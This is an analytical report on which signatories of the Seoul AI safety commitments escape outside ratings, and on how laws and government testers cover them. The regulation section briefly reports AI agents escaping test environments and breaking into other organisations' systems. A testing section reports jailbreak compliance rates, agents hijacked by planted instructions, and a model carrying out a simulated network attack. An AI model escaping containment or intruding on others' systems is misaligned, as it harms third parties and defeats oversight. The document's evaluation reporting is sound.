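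Decisions to halt are the hardest to observe. A company may test an unreleased model, find it too dangerous and stop without the public ever hearing of it. If another company carries on despite the same result, the public sees an ordinary product launch. Thorough published test results would help tell these cases apart, but for 13 of the 20 signatories, no current rater checks whether they publish such results before each release.

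## Does it matter that a company goes unrated?

When nobody rates a company, outsiders know less about it. The company may also be less careful than it would be if it were rated, but the evidence that ratings change behaviour is mixed. Ratings have led AI companies to disclose more, at least for a while, but there is little sign that they have changed how any company handles severe risks. Studies of industrial polluters suggest that rated firms reduce their pollution and that their unrated competitors usually don't.

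### How a rating could change a company

In theory, a rating works through comparison and publicity. The rater publishes scores side by side, journalists report them, and people the company depends on start to complain. Engineers may prefer to work for a competitor, customers may switch, investors may worry about lawsuits, and regulators may look harder at the companies near the bottom. According to Chicago Booth Review (2015), companies can't easily ignore even ratings they dislike, because investors, consumers and employees pay attention to those ratings.

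A rating can also help companies that want to improve. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to something difficult, such as hiring outside auditors, its competitors can no longer easily call the idea impractical. Yoshua Bengio, a grader for the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, said in the institute's announcement that he hoped the index would encourage competitors to act more responsibly. Unrated companies can learn from ratings too. Samsung, for example, could read SaferAI's published comments on twelve other companies' frameworks and copy the best parts.

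Ratings can also backfire. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may make strong commitments mainly to protect their reputation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes companies that gave less after a rater recognised them as generous. The researchers suspect that managers were wary of the extra attention and did not want shareholders to think they were wasting money. Financial analysts and institutional investors eventually penalised companies with favourable ratings. An AI company with a good safety grade could face similar doubts from investors who would prefer it to move faster.

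### What happened when raters graded polluters

The best evidence on how firms respond to being rated comes from environmental ratings. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines firms that received their first rating when KLD Research and Analytics, whose ratings help investors choose socially responsible companies, expanded its coverage. Firms with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain.

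Several of the barely checked AI developers could easily improve, for instance by publishing a short framework. If AI companies respond to ratings as the polluters did, a rater that leaves out likely low scorers misses the companies it could influence most.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, asked whether a rating also affects the rated firm's competitors. They tracked the pounds of toxic chemicals that 252 American firms reported to the government from 2000 to 2004. The rating agency KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed companies in 2001 and to the next 2,000 in 2003. It chose them by size, so firms that already planned to clean up could not volunteer for a rating.

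Sharkey and Bromley calculated the percentage of each firm's peers (companies with similar product descriptions) that had a rating. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as its location. The table shows their coefficients as percentages.

| Type of firm | Change in emissions for each extra percentage point of peers with a rating |
|---|---|
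| Poor rating | −15% |
| Good, mixed or neutral rating | −9% |
| No rating | −1% (not statistically significant) |
| No rating, in a heavily regulated industry | −7% |

These percentages are too large to take literally. If they held over a wider range, rating another tenth of a firm's peers would more than halve the emissions of an unrated firm in a regulated industry. The contrast between types of firm is more believable. Rated firms cut their emissions when more of their peers were rated, while unrated firms on average did not. The exception was heavily regulated industries, such as mining, chemicals and electricity, where unrated firms also cut their emissions. Strong competition alone did not have this effect on unrated firms.

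Sharkey and Bromley's results also suggest that being rated at all may matter more than being rated poorly. Firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings reduced their emissions compared with unrated firms, and their reductions did not differ significantly from those of firms with poor ratings.

For unrated AI developers, the average result is discouraging. The three most detailed AI ratings already cover three-quarters of the signatories, while in the pollution study an average of about a quarter of a firm's peers were rated. If having rated peers were enough to make a company more careful, MiniMax and Inflection AI should already be more careful, yet neither had published a framework by December 2025.

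The result for regulated industries is more hopeful because AI law is growing. Sharkey and Bromley note that firms often copy each other when they are unsure what a law requires. But in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute still complained in its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* that AI companies had "no common regulatory floor".

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. The law required polluters to report their emissions, and inspectors could fine them for lying. Sharkey and Bromley found that the reductions were not smaller in states with frequent inspections. Smaller reductions there would have suggested false reporting elsewhere. AI raters have no comparable independent measure. They mostly read documents, so a company can raise its score by publishing a better policy without changing what it does.

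Investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares, and AI safety grades have no obvious equivalent audience. All the firms in the study were American and publicly traded, while four of the five signatories without a current score are based outside the United States. KLD did not assign its ratings at random, and five years may have been too short to see unrated firms respond.

### Have ratings changed AI companies?

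The clearest evidence that being rated has an effect comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that submitted reports on themselves for the second edition, in May 2024, disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company scored in both editions disclosed something new, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies also set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

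Some of this information was easy for companies to reveal. Several clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. Others disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for their main models, or explained how they enforced their usage policies. These disclosures are useful, but few bear directly on severe risks.

In 2025 the average fell to about 41. The team had changed the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which the team scored for the first time that year, the average would be about 46. But some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by even more.

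Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle in 2025. The researchers infer that big companies want to avoid an especially low score but see little reward for a high one. If they are right, ratings most influence companies that would otherwise score near the bottom, which is a reason to include weak performers. xAI is a counterexample, since it came joint last.

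Companies have also become more willing to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

| Edition of the AI Safety Index | Companies graded | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| July 2025 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the first survey, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The institute took one step off the transparency grade of companies that did not engage. OpenAI joined xAI and Zhipu AI in answering the next survey (Future of Life Institute, *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered in December. Cumming (2025) called this "a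 win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

The number of companies answering the survey stayed at five in July 2026, but the companies changed. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not reply, and at least one other American company took its place. So companies that have taken part can stop, and outsiders have particular reason to want answers about xAI.

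Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He may be right, but he did not name a company or describe a change, and his own organisation runs the survey. The evidence that ratings influence AI companies still comes mainly from the raters. It would be more convincing if a company said that a bad grade had led it to run a new test or delay a release.

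Answering a survey is also much easier than changing a safety practice. The institute's survey had 85 questions in 2024 and 35 in 2026, so participation may have risen partly because the survey got shorter. The grades of the six companies included in every edition are a better, though still rough, test of whether safety practices changed.

| Company | Overall score, December 2024 | Overall score, July 2026 |
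|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.28 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.32 |

Four companies improved and two got worse. If AI companies behaved like Chatterji and Toffel's polluters, those at the bottom should have improved most. Meta, which was last, doubled its score, but xAI, just above it, slipped further. All four that improved had started answering the survey, so graders may partly have rewarded them for better information. The institute also changed its indicators and its panel over this period.

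We can compare companies inside and outside the Index by whether they have published a safety framework. In December 2024, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI got an F for frameworks because they had not published any. A year later Meta and xAI had, so five of the six graded companies had a framework, compared with seven of the other 14 signatories to the Seoul commitments. We would expect this difference if grades worked. But the graded companies were also among the most capable and prominent, and the Seoul deadline for publishing came only two months after the first grades, so they might well have published anyway. Zhipu AI has now been graded in four editions and still has not published a framework.

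Journalists can have more influence than raters. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Index with a public whistleblowing policy, and it published the policy only after the media reported on its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. An unrated company can face the same kind of pressure if reporters cover it.

Being graded by the Future of Life Institute did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta from weakening their pledges to pause, but readers of the institute's Index did find out. The Index does not cover Microsoft or G42, whose frameworks had similar conditions for halting, so its readers would not learn if either company weakened those conditions.

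### The case for rating only a few companies

The main argument for narrow coverage is that the most capable models carry the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition cites Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run. Models from Naver or Inflection AI are unlikely to match this. A rater with a spare month could probably do more good by examining Anthropic's next model closely than by writing a first report on either company.

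Careful rating is also slow. The Transparency Index rates 13 companies a year, and adding seven more could mean publishing less often or checking each company less thoroughly. A late rating is of limited use when companies release new models every few months.

Holding small companies to the same standards as large ones may also be unfair. For the first edition of its ratings, the Future of Life Institute considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It decided against this to keep the method simple, and found that the adjustment would not have changed the ranking. The decision was easy with only six companies, most of them large. A rater that added Magic or Inflection AI would have to think harder about whether a start-up needs the same committees and auditors as Google.

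Sharkey and Bromley also offer some support for narrow coverage, suggesting that rating every firm may be inefficient where unrated firms follow their rated peers. But they found this pattern only in heavily regulated industries, so it is a weak argument for ignoring AI companies that face little regulation.

### The case for rating more of them

Supporters of broader coverage can argue that companies should be checked on the promises they made. Governments announced the Seoul signatories together, so a company that later ignored the commitments got the same favourable publicity as one that kept them. If raters check only the most capable developers, the others can keep that credit while doing little to honour the commitments. This argument doesn't depend on how dangerous their models are.

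When a rater assesses only published frameworks, a company can also avoid a bad score by not publishing one. The pollution evidence suggests that leaving such companies out removes pressure that might have improved them.

Once people have copied an open model's weights, the risk of misuse depends little on how well known the developer is. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for releasing model weights, because people who want to misuse a model can easily remove its safeguards. The same is true of weights from the Technology Innovation Institute or any other developer.

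Mistral objects to how the Index treats open models. It told Axios that the method penalises them even though businesses that use open weights can add the controls they need. It also described "open, independently scrutinized models" as a check on the power of a few companies. That is a reasonable defence of open release, but it depends on someone scrutinising the models, so it is a better argument for rating more open developers than for rating fewer.

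The danger added by another open model depends on what it can do. A weak model adds little if anyone can already download a better one. The case for rating a developer is much stronger if its models are close to the best open ones or are improving quickly.

Raters that wait for a company to reach the frontier also start late. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not receive its first grade from the Future of Life Institute until July, so raters had no earlier scores to show whether its practices had improved or worsened as its models became more capable. A short annual assessment of promising developers would provide that history.

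### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

Part of the disagreement is about what ratings are for. Someone who wants to reduce the largest risks will care most about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while someone who wants companies to keep their word will want all 20 signatories checked. Evidence can't settle which aim matters more, but pursuing both need not take much more of a rater's time. A yes-or-no check of whether each signatory has a framework, thresholds and published test results would take far less work than a full rating, so the main dispute is over which companies should get a full rating.

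Whether it matters that a company goes unrated depends partly on how capable its models are. Researchers could run the same tests on every signatory's best model to measure how much it helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons, then compare the results with the thresholds in the leading companies' frameworks. If the less-checked companies' models fell well short, rating only some companies would miss little of the most serious risk. If a model crossed a threshold at which Anthropic or OpenAI would require stronger safeguards, its developer should get a full rating regardless of its leaderboard rank.

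The answer also depends on whether a rating would change how those companies behave. The Future of Life Institute picks companies partly for their capability, so we can't learn much from the few it has added to its Index. A better test would be to randomly choose about half of the 13 signatories outside the Index, grade them for two years, and see whether they began to publish more test results before releasing models than the other half did. With so few companies, only a large effect would be detectable. The researchers would also need to record what both groups were publishing beforehand, to see whether both improved. Equal improvement could mean that the ungraded companies had copied the graded ones, or that a new law had affected everyone.

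## Do laws and government testers reach the companies that ratings miss?

Laws and government testers mostly do not reach these companies. The European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring some AI developers to write safety frameworks, but these laws apply mainly to the largest models, whose developers the raters already cover. All eight non-publishers probably fall below the American thresholds. The EU's rules could reach a few more companies, but most of what companies disclose under them goes to a regulator, not the public. Government testers have published detailed results on Z.ai's models, but apparently nothing on the five signatories without a current score.

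### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all providers, and the third applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones.

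The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). The experts who led the drafting think this threshold will soon be too low. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier. If the Commission agrees, the less capable signatories will stay outside the chapter, but if it leaves the threshold alone, more of them will come under it as they train larger models.

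The chapter requires more than the Seoul commitments do. A company must define measurable tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Every revision must include a changelog explaining what changed and why, which would address one of Stelling and colleagues' criticisms of existing frameworks. Before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and how it tested for them. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced models, unless an equally safe model is already available to them, and report some serious incidents within two days.

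However, the public may see little of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. It has to publish a summary only if doing so is needed to reduce systemic risks, and no summary is required for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than others. A company could therefore follow the Code and still break its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

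### Which signatories signed the Code

By September 2026, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had signed the full Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The other ten, including Z.ai, are not on the Commission's list. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the Code from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

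A company that does not sign the GPAI Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Other companies must show in their own way that they comply with the Act, which is less convenient. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

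The Act's duties also apply to openly released models. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation, but not if they have systemic risk. This matters for Z.ai, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, which all release open models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that European businesses are using more Chinese models, partly because they cost less. It also reports that about 190 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer has. Labelling is one of the practices that Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI endorsed at Seoul.

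Mistral and IBM are the only non-publishers that signed the Code. IBM's models are probably too small for the safety chapter to apply. Mistral's position is less clear. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI models, has estimated that Mistral Large 2 passed 10^25 operations. But Mistral released that model in July 2024, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If one of Mistral's newer models has systemic risk, the AI Office should already have Mistral's unpublished framework.

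### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The AI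 Safety Index's graders have trouble finding evidence on these same subjects.

Virkkunen would not say which companies had received the safety questions, but she said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission has asked Z.ai or MiniMax anything about safety, or what they answered. More than 30 companies got a separate set of questions about copyright. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine the company for not replying.

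The best-known cases so far involve OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most closely rated companies. In October the Commission asked both about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations but had not opened any, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

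The Commission has limited staff for anything beyond such cases. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. A small team will probably spend most of its time on the most capable models, for the same reason that raters do. Whistleblowers at any provider can contact the AI Office through a tool it has set up, which gives it a source of information that most raters lack.

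### American state laws and their thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Their reports on new models must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The frameworks and model reports are public. Incident reports are confidential, but the state will publish anonymised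 summaries of them from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

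The table estimates which signatories pass the two thresholds, assuming that all three states use California's cutoff. Few companies publish how much computing power they use, so the last column is less certain.

| Seoul signatories | EU Code of Practice | Revenue above $500 million in 2025 (estimate) | Model above 10^26 operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Yes |
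| xAI | Signed one chapter | Yes, with affiliates | Yes |
| Meta | Declined | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Possibly |
| Nvidia | Not signed | Yes | Possibly |
| IBM | Signed | Yes | Probably not |
| G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics | Not signed | Yes (G42 probably) | Probably not |
| Cohere, Mistral AI | Signed | Probably not | Probably not |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not signed | Probably not | Probably not |

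On these estimates, five signatories are large frontier developers, three might be, and 12 are not. The five are the American companies that appear in all three detailed ratings. The 12 include all eight non-publishers. State law therefore turns the Seoul promise into a legal duty mainly for companies that had already kept it. The law still has some value, because a company like Meta can no longer withdraw its framework or quietly rewrite it.

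Z.ai, for example, is a capable developer that falls far below the thresholds. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). If revenue kept doubling, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so Z.ai would first pass the revenue test in 2029.

A rough calculation suggests that its models are also too small. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, released in early 2026, uses about 40 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and that it trained the model on about 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

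6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24

This is about a fifteenth of the state threshold and slightly below the EU's. The figure excludes later stages of training, which could push a newer version over 10^25. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. American state law doesn't let regulators do the same for Z.ai, however capable its models become.

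Of the companies that are seldom rated, Microsoft and Amazon have the most to disclose under these laws. If either has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California already requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessment. Anyone could compare that summary with the company's framework.

### National rules in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI must follow China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which led to many of the filings and security assessments described earlier. These measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model that 01.AI adapts for a business customer abroad may fall outside them. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also began writing rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, which could affect MiniMax considerably. *China works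 on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities were building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. None of these rules or plans requires a company to publish a safety framework.

Chinese rules have not led companies to publish many safety test results either. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Z.ai and MiniMax, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine had one by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have run tests privately. The count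 also treats minor releases like major ones, so 3.6% probably understates how often companies publish results for their main models. The figures combine all nine companies, but they are some of the only evidence on MiniMax's conduct.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to both Samsung and Naver. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set at the same level as California's, must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. Samsung and Naver probably have no model that large, and the Act would not require them to publish the results if they did. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised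 not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The United Arab Emirates has no general AI law that would require G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute to assess severe risks. It has a data protection law and a non-binding charter of AI principles. The institute also belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, so under such a law the state would be supervising itself. The strictest outside rules on G42 are probably American. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. G42's reports to American officials mainly cover who can use the chips, not what its models can do.

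### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments also test some models themselves. The main American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluating the systems of America's "adversaries". The center can test an open model without the developer's permission.

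CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, it estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

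CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the most useful for this comparison, because Z.ai is a Seoul signatory without a framework. CAISI ran the model on its own servers in the summer of 2026, and the table shows some of the results as percentages. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, and CTF Archive Diamond consists of difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench tests how well a model rewrites software in another programming language, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

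| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

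The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to develop an attack step by step and nothing in the request sounded malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Public attacks designed to hijack AI agents never succeeded against it. These results are a best case because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

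Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI gave the public information that raters could not have found in Z.ai's documents. CAISI may continue to do this, since NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

Government testers have also covered Moonshot, a Chinese developer that is neither a Seoul signatory nor in the AI Safety Index. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten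 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

These tests leave out most of what a rating covers. They measure what a model can do and how easily it can be misused, but not whether its developer tested it before release, has thresholds or protects whistleblowers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models on its own servers, not through the companies' online services, which might have additional filters.

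CAISI is also less neutral than a rater should be. Its tasks include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, and its evaluation of DeepSeek covered cost and market share as well as security. Its benchmark results are still credible, because it describes its methods in detail and reports findings that favour Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Its choice of companies is a bigger problem, because it seems to select Chinese models that rival American ones. Its list of publications appears to include no evaluation of a model from MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute.

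### Voluntary reports to the G7

Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and label AI-generated content. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers in full online, but nobody verifies them.

About 20 organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025. Four were Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the others were Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Microsoft's report is the most useful addition, because neither the AI Safety Index nor the Transparency Index has a current score for the company. None of the five signatories without a current score took part. Companies from outside the G7 can also submit reports, as AI21 Labs of Israel did, so Samsung and Naver could have submitted them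 too.

### Which gaps remain

The table compares what regulators and the public can learn under these arrangements. "Largest developers" means the five to eight signatories that probably pass the state thresholds.

| Information | What regulators can get | What the public can get |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks of the largest developers, and changes to them | Full text | Published versions, under state law |
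| Frameworks of the eight non-publishers | Full text in the EU, if a model has systemic risk | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it or the EU requires a summary |
| Risk assessments before release | Full reports in the EU, for models with systemic risk | Summaries from the largest developers |
| Security of model weights | Answers to the Commission's questions | Whatever companies choose to publish |
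| Serious incidents | Reports within days | Anonymised summaries in California |
| Dangerous abilities of open models | Results of any test they run | Results that testers publish, so far for a few Chinese developers |

SB 53 most helps people who want to know whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI has changed its framework. Before the law, a company could have stopped publishing its framework without legal risk. Raters were already reading these frameworks, but they can now count more on having them to grade.

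Regulators have gained more access to information than the public has. The AI Office can ask about the security of model weights and the results of internal tests, which the Future of Life Institute cannot verify. If it asked Mistral or Z.ai, it might learn more in a few weeks than raters have in two years. But the Commission has not said which companies it questioned about safety, and it might never publish the answers. Article 52 of the AI Act does require it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which outsiders could at least learn which companies must give the AI Office a framework.

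The law has changed very little for 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. None of the five signed the EU Code, and all of them probably fall below the state thresholds. National rules apply to most of them but do not require them to publish anything about severe risks. This would be reasonable if their models were too weak to be dangerous, which is the assumption behind thresholds based on computing power. GLM-5.2 is a reason to doubt that assumption, because it was probably the best open model in the world in June 2026 and its developer was far too small for any of the three state laws to cover.
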